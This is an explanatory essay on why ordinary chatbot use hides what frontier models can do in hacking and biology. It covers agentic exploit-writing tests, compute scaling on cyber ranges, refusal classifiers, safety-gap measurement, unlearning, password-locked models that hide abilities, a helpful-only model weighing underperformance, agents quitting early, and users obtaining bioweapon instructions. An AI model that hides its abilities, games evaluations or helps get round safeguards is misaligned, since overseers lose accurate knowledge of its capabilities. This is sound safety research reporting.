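Dreyfuss and Raux then showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. All of the answers were useless, but some were sillier than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one doesn't help, but a recommendation for baby food seems much stranger. Among those who saw the sillier mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others, although the chatbot was highly accurate overall.

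A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it. Those who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. But failures on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on complex ones. People may therefore keep using a tool that fails at simple tasks, even if those failures lower their opinion of AI.

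Many users may draw no conclusion about whether a model is dangerous from how it handles everyday tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would answer another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, it didn't. Someone who sees a model miscount coffee mugs may, rightly, never connect this with its ability in computer security.

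The task in Kelly and colleagues' test has little in common with writing exploits. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Exploit writing almost entirely involves text and symbols. In Epoch AI's analysis, models that were relatively good at operating software tended to be relatively bad at vision, though that pattern was only borderline significant and came from models released up to 2025.

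Unreliability would hinder some harmful projects more than others. If each step of a plan has a 98% chance of success and nothing catches the errors, a 100-step plan works only about 13% of the time. But someone writing an exploit can run it, see whether it worked and try again. The stronger model in the table fails the hard task half the time, which would be unacceptable in a payroll system. With five independent attempts, it would still produce at least one working exploit 97% of the time.

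## What do hazardous tasks need that an ordinary chat product lacks?

Five attempts at an exploit are useful only to someone who can run each one and see whether it worked. An ordinary chat window offers no way to do that, so a model can look harmless in one product and dangerous in another, even if neither product filters its answers.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is the best-documented example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model achieved and the fairly simple software around it.

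### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

The team put a program and its source code inside a sandboxed container without internet access and ran Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. Their one-paragraph instructions essentially asked the model to find a security flaw in the program.

From there the model worked alone. It typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated these steps until it either reported that there was no flaw or wrote up what it had found, with a demonstration exploit.

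The team ran many copies of the model in parallel and pointed each at a different file so that they didn't all find the same flaw. The team started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

In one experiment, models tried to write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in another 29 cases. The target was a test version without the browser's process sandbox, which contains the damage from a successful attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer.

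The team also searched for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw combines small mistakes in how the system tracks which pieces of data have arrived. Triggering it requires a number so extreme that normal traffic never contains it, which helps explain why nobody had found it by accident.

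The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model overnight to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. This is an anecdote with no count of failed attempts, and Anthropic's engineers know far more about AI agents than most people do. Still, it suggests that a layperson with the right set-up would not need to know much about hacking.

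### Does the credit belong to the model or to the set-up?

The Firefox experiment is good evidence that success depends on the model's ability, and not just on making a thousand guesses for the machinery to sort through. Opus 4.6 also had several hundred attempts and almost always failed.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that compared more models. It used ExploitBench, which contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Every model used the same software and had up to 300 turns to build an exploit. In this setup, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so on any. One other model succeeded on two, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

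A better scaffold raised one model's score from zero to two, while a better model scored 21 with the ordinary scaffold. Human help can also sometimes make up for a weaker model. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, without any help after the first request. An outside company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

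Extra attempts also stop helping when a task is beyond the model. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them because of Linux's several layers of defence. It did write exploits that work for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

### Somewhere to test a guess

The FreeBSD flaw shows why it matters to have somewhere to run the program. FreeBSD has a standard defence against that type of flaw, and Carlini and colleagues admit they might have concluded from reading the code that nobody could exploit it. The attempt to build an exploit showed that the defence didn't cover that piece of code. A model in a chat window could have given the plausible but wrong answer, and the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

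Running the program also solves much of the problem of made-up results. The team used a tool that detects whether a program has misused its memory, which has a definite answer. When Anthropic earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Without the tool, many of a chatbot's bug reports could be made up, and someone who has seen one invent a book title might expect most of them to be.

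Other flaws are harder to check automatically. A login page that lets people in without a password is doing something its designers didn't want, but the program doesn't crash or misuse memory. Mythos Preview found many such flaws, though confirming them takes more judgement.

Someone also has to decide which confirmed flaws are serious. Anthropic hired security professionals to review the model's reports before sending them to developers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the first 198 reports. A casual user doesn't have the memory tool or these reviewers.

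### Keeping the model at work

A scaffold also has to keep a model going on a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the record of earlier steps with a summary to make room for new ones.

Models also tend to stop too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check how much time, money and computing they had left. Both finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course, although it had 110 hours left.

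Those were only two projects, and they involved research rather than hacking. But the same thing happened on PostTrainBench, another test of long tasks, where someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

One version of ExploitBench automatically reminded models to keep working. Mythos Preview took full control on almost half of the flaws even without these reminders, and the total of 21 includes both versions. This part of the scaffold may matter less as models get better at persisting. But a chat user usually sees the model stop after one reply and takes that reply as its best effort.

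### How much computing a hard task takes

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task. Testers often measure it in tokens, counting the text the model reads, its reasoning and its output. A model given too little compute can fail a task it is able to do, as an expert might in an exam that ended after five minutes.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 publication from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. AISI set its limit at 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

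AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding around 5.4 points, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Each equal gain therefore costs more than the last, but AISI's runs were still inexpensive, averaging about $10 at the 50-million limit, with none above $60.

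*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. It compared the usual budgets with larger ones on five benchmarks, using six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts the software reported whether each answer was right.

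| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

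The two largest gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Testers already use large budgets on the software tests, so the small gains there don't mean that programming needs little computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increases from a lower starting point of 1 million tokens to 10 million.

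Of these tests, HealthBench is the closest to what people ask chatbots. All six models stopped improving on it within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more computing made almost no difference. The way the test grades answers may partly explain this. But if ordinary health questions behave the same way, someone who asks them would gain almost nothing from a huge budget and couldn't tell from the answers how much that budget would improve a model's hacking.

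McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's hacking tests, in which ten models attempted 71 puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are a lower bound on what they could do.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets, roughly in proportion to how long they would take a skilled person. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working hours, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert around 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

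In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Those tokens amount to roughly 55 million words, counting text again each time the model reread it. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

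A real attack would be harder, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. But many people could afford $168. An ordinary chat differs more in how long the model works than in cost. A user who expects an answer within a minute never sees what the model could do in 15 hours.

### Many attempts, and knowing which one worked

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total computing budget, counting the task as solved if any of the ten was right. Using ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

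A user who asks a chatbot the same question ten times still has to know which answer to believe. When models could keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam and were told each time whether they were right, their score rose by 25.2 points after the first answer. Without that feedback it rose by 9.3 points, and even that overstates the gain, because a question counted as solved if the model gave the right answer at any point. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks.

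An attacker can test each exploit, so one success can make up for hundreds of failures, as long as somebody pays for them. AISI and Irregular recommend measuring this as cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

Each success costs least at an intermediate budget. A very small budget makes successes so rare that each one is expensive, while a very large one wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

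The OpenBSD search cost under $20 per run on average, but it took about a thousand runs to find the worst flaw, so a flaw that serious cost close to $20,000 to find. The search also produced several dozen lesser findings. If that means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500. A curious person who spent $20 on one run would almost certainly have missed the worst flaw and might have found nothing.

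These results may not carry over to biology. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. A faulty program can crash within seconds, whereas a laboratory experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons unrelated to the instructions. A model can write a hundred versions of a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to try them, which requires equipment, materials and practical skill that no scaffold provides.

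### Which models people actually use

Most people also use weaker models, or weaker settings, than the testers do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the closest a chat product comes to a larger computing budget, but few people had been using them. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison 2025).

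So before that release, on a typical day, more than nine in ten paying Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model that they were already paying for. They would have had to choose it from a menu. (The figures are daily, so the share who had ever tried one was presumably higher.)

These numbers are old, and OpenAI has changed its defaults several times since. For a while, ChatGPT automatically sent some difficult questions to a reasoning model. Gizmodo reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped doing this for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, so they got the quick model unless they selected reasoning themselves.

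In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default and gave free users a button that makes it think for longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Luna is the smallest model in its family. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer get OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI objected that Luna was still better than the previous free default. Both can be right, because the free product keeps improving but remains behind the best one.

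In the summer of 2026, subscribers had a slider that set how much reasoning the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even at the maximum setting, they were using a model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy when AISI tested it with the safeguards off. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts.

### Models with restricted access

The public couldn't use Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 organisations in the programme that received the model, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Members of the public who read about Mythos Preview that week and then tried Claude were using a different model.

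Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the filtered counterpart of Mythos 5, to everyone. OpenAI also reserves its models' strongest hacking abilities for selected defenders, so AI companies now help decide which security teams get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out.

Anthropic has since widened access. In August, it let eligible business customers use Mythos 5 through a security tool, on code they had authorised it to examine, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass verification. These customers are still mostly professionals checking their own systems, so the public learns about their experience only if they choose to describe it.

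Companies never release some of their models. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an internal system called Model 2, which its staff use heavily for coding, agent work and producing training data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them.

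In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic considers Model 2 only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the improvement is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had a better model than the public in August 2026, but the difference probably mattered less than the filters on Fable 5 and the software that people used it with. However, Anthropic became less sure of its assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

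### How the gap is narrowing

People who use coding agents already have much of what an ordinary chat lacks, including the tools, the environment and often the means of checking results. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw with Claude Code, and millions of people now use similar agents. Criminals have noticed this, as has anyone who builds agents from publicly available frameworks.

Researchers also publish some of the specialised software. Cheng and colleagues released the scaffold and data for one of their tests, in which models try to steal simulated funds from smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency). Other researchers need such releases to repeat the work, but they also save newcomers some effort.

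Prices are also falling. Mythos Preview was to cost participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after their initial credits ran out. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is stronger and costs about two-thirds less, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. At those prices, a thousand-run search that cost $20,000 would cost about $6,400 if it used the same number of tokens.

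The strongest models are spreading only slightly more slowly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5 made a model of that class publicly available, though with filters.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models without a company's permission. On hacking tests, AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. At the newer pace, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but it could well take longer because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend when it appeared.

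This changes little for someone who only types questions into a chat window. But the main things a programmer with a coding agent still lacks are a reason to attack software and a strong model that will help.

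## How do refusals and filters hide what a model can do?

A programmer who uses Fable 5.2 already has a strong model, but Anthropic trained it to refuse some requests. Anthropic also runs classifiers that can block an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered.

Refusal training comes late in a model's development. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text and picks up much of what the text contains, including material on viruses and software flaws. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. For some requests the best-rated reply is a refusal, so the model becomes much more likely to refuse. This training doesn't reward the model for forgetting anything, and the model needs much of the same knowledge to help students, doctors and programmers.

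A classifier can check a request before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it, without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system for hacking requests. A probe, a small detector that uses the numbers the model computes while processing text, screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate language model checks it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

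### Why a refusal reveals so little about ability

When a model replies "I can't help with that", the user can't tell from those words whether it is unable to help or was trained not to.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could design a dangerous virus. If the model would refuse the request 95% of the time whether or not it had the ability, then seeing it refuse, even ten times, leaves that estimate at 50%.

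The two rates probably differ a little in practice. A more capable model may be better at recognising what it should refuse, so refusals can be slight evidence of ability. If the capable model refuses 97% of the time and the incapable one 95%, ten independent refusals raise the chance that the model is capable from 50% to about 55%, a shift too small to deserve much weight.

An incapable model would rarely answer a hazardous question correctly, so a correct answer would be much better evidence of capability than a refusal. Safeguards keep users from seeing that evidence by blocking such answers.

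### Comparing models with and without safeguards

Researchers can measure what refusals hide by testing the same model with its safeguards and without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The study uses two formulas:

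effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are fairly harmless on their own. The researchers recorded only which of the four options the model gave the highest probability, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused.

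The compliance rate comes from a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. Another language model classified each reply as complying or refusing.

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The table applies those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest models to show how the formula works.

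| | Smallest Llama model | Largest Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Effective dangerous capability at 5% compliance | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective dangerous capability at 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |

One of the two models is about 400 times the size of the other and knows much more, but they are almost indistinguishable until their safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families. The safety gap widened as models grew, while the score with safeguards stayed roughly constant. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception, since it complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards on.

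The trend in the scores matters more than their absolute values. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so if it also agreed to 95% of harmful requests, it would score 0.24 without knowing any of the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues call the score a proxy because it multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by the rate at which the model answers harmful ones. If models are less accurate on the harmful questions, the score overstates the danger. The team would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous.

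They also caution that two model families may not represent the rest, and that these models had fairly limited safeguards. But the most relevant finding doesn't depend on the formula. The models' knowledge was about the same before and after the researchers removed the safeguards, so the safeguards had not been limiting it.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic's June 2026 models show the same thing at the frontier, in a practical skill rather than multiple-choice knowledge. The company sorted crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox into 50 groups and gave each model five tries per group at turning one into a working exploit. The target again lacked the browser's process sandbox. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%.

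When Fable 5's classifiers fired in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic said it didn't publish hacking scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers fired consistently on every hacking test, which made its performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. So a member of the public who tried to measure Fable 5's skill at writing exploits would have got a result about a tenth as good as the underlying model's.

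The classifiers don't always flag an attempt immediately. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early steps of building an exploit can look much like debugging, so a user might watch a model do competent, unremarkable work for some time before the switch.

Anthropic's apps tell the user when another model has taken over. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 instead get a block by default, with a category for the reason. These notices are useful, but they're based on what the classifier detected, so they don't show whether Fable could have done the task.

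### Suppressing an ability and removing it

Refusal training and classifiers suppress an ability but leave it in the model, so users can sometimes still reach it by rewording a request or using a different kind of account. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and that the answers it obtained by exploiting them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

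The most direct way to keep an ability out of a model is never to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models whose developers had filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data. The models did poorly on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. This is good evidence that the knowledge was really removed, because experiments on deliberately hidden abilities have found that much less training is usually enough to restore them.

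AISI also sees early evidence that filtering training data works, but thinks it is unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice. A model trained on filtered data can still read a document that a user gives it. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. A company can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but Mythos Preview's skill at exploits seems to have come from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which no company would want to give up.

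Developers can still choose not to train a hazardous skill further. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, was comparable to Fable 5 on many evaluations but weaker at attacking software and at dangerous biology. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. If both models refused a user's requests in these areas, the user could not have told that Fable 5 was the more capable one.

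Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it to do badly on chosen material while keeping its other abilities. This is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered text, but most of the recent evidence suggests that it works less well. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) cites evaluations in which existing methods often hid knowledge without erasing it. Previously dormant parts of the model learned to suppress the knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) attributes the same conclusion only to "some studies".

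*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines "benign relearning", in which a model that has apparently forgotten something can produce it again after further training on text that doesn't contain it. A model can't learn a fact from text that lacks it, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The paper also proposes an unlearning method that consistently reduced this effect, so the problem may lie in current methods rather than in unlearning itself.

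Unlearning can also mislead people who test whether it worked. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may fail a question in one form and still answer an equivalent question in another. Some methods make a model produce nonsense on the subject being unlearned, according to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). A user would naturally take nonsense for ignorance, so it hides what the model can do more convincingly than a refusal does.

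### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial model could do if it didn't refuse, so it is hard to check whether a test has found all of its abilities. Researchers have therefore built models and hidden known abilities in them.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt that supplies the skill itself doesn't count as reasonable. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not. A capability that a model possesses but doesn't exhibit is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that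 works.

Researchers trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Without the password, the model wrote poor code but never refused a request. The other tasks were mathematics, finding mistakes in code, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and a toy puzzle.

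The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others too, sometimes even when they had different passwords.

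When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed well below the level the password would have unlocked, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude. Anyone testing a model that may be better than every available source of examples faces the same problem.

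If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can let the model try many times and reward its successes. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and finding mistakes in code. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it gave few correct answers to reward.

These locks were fairly easy to open, but Greenblatt and colleagues doubt that naturally hidden abilities are always this easy to unlock. A password is a simple rule, whereas a real model's performance may depend on context in complicated ways. When they trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still few. They also did not specifically try to build locks that would withstand clever prompting.

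*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tested models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. The researchers hid the abilities behind a password using a method based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. They then compared three ways of recovering the abilities: prompting, activation steering (altering the model's internal numbers while it runs) and fine-tuning.

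On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both the ordinary locked models and the tougher ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning revealed what the tougher models could do. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

An ordinary user of a chat product can only write prompts, so they could have tried every wording in the programming task and still concluded that the model couldn't program well. Government testers can have a similar problem. AISI often can't fine-tune the models it examines, and it lists this among the reasons it may underestimate what they can do.

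Both experiments show that a model can appear much weaker than it is. They don't show that this happens by accident in commercial models, or that any model performs worse in response to signs that it is being tested.

### Why developers test versions that don't refuse

Developers can get past refusals more simply by making a version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 for much of its biological testing, including exercises in which experts sought help with every stage of developing a weapon. The final model would have refused many of their requests, so the experts would have learned more about its refusals than about its abilities.

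In one of these trials, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Refusals would have hidden both the help and the gaps.

Sometimes a model refuses a task it couldn't do anyway. For its July 2026 system card, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The finished model refused, while the helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well below the ability needed. Someone who saw only the refusal might have wrongly assumed that the model had this ability and that training kept it from using it.

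Helpful-only tests have weaknesses too. Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 that it never directly compared with the final model, though it expects the two had similar abilities. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or doing less than its best on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference. Removing safeguards from a finished model can also damage it, which would lead a tester to underestimate the original. In Dombrowski and colleagues' study, some versions without safeguards scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, while others lost almost nothing.

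Other companies have published much less testing of this kind. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Such tests matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it.

The public almost never uses a model without its filters. The contractors who worked for eleven months without Anthropic's biological classifiers were a rare exception. The public does see the filters, often in places where they make little sense.

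### What people conclude from a blocked request

The day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and classifiers passed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

An episode like that doesn't show whether the model is weak or dangerous, because the classifier reacted to the subject of the question and would have done so whether or not the model could design a virus. Yet someone who expected the most capable model in the world may decide that it's useless, since it apparently can't answer a school biology question. Someone else may conclude that Anthropic must be hiding something terrifying if it has to block even that.

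The strictness of the whole system is somewhat better evidence that a model is dangerous than any single block. Blocking paying customers is expensive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A company that accepts such losses probably believes its model is dangerous. But Anthropic also concedes that it put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, so some of the blocking reflected haste.

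The rate of blocking can also change greatly while the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards and cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) lists interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology among the tasks users could now do with fewer interruptions. A nurse who found Fable 5 much better at medical questions that month would have been noticing a change in the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the safeguards still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

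In September, Anthropic began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. This was partly why the model's classifiers blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was a sensible limit, since defenders need to find flaws to fix them. But the change gave the public access only to flaw-finding, which earlier models were already good at.

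Filters also most affect the people best able to judge a model. A security researcher may trigger the cyber classifiers all day, while somebody planning a holiday never does. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the restrictions were hindering legitimate network defenders as well as researchers who attack systems to test them. Verification programmes give some of these people access, but the rest are blocked or see a weaker model's work. Their honest report that the public model isn't much use for attacks would describe the product accurately but understate what the model itself can do.

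These blocks are at least visible. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at building rival frontier models. Researchers objected fiercely, and a day after the announcement Anthropic agreed to switch such users openly to Opus 4.8 instead. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Under the original plan, an academic measuring how well Fable 5 could do this kind of AI research would have recorded too low a score, with no sign in the answers that anything was wrong.

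## When someone does reach a hazardous ability, who finds out?

Safeguards sometimes fail to stop a user from getting a dangerous answer. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received detailed instructions.

In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) writes that the Journal interviewed current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the ChatGPT conversations, and people familiar with the matter said the experts judged some answers "deadly accurate". Employees thought a high school biology student could have followed some of the instructions.

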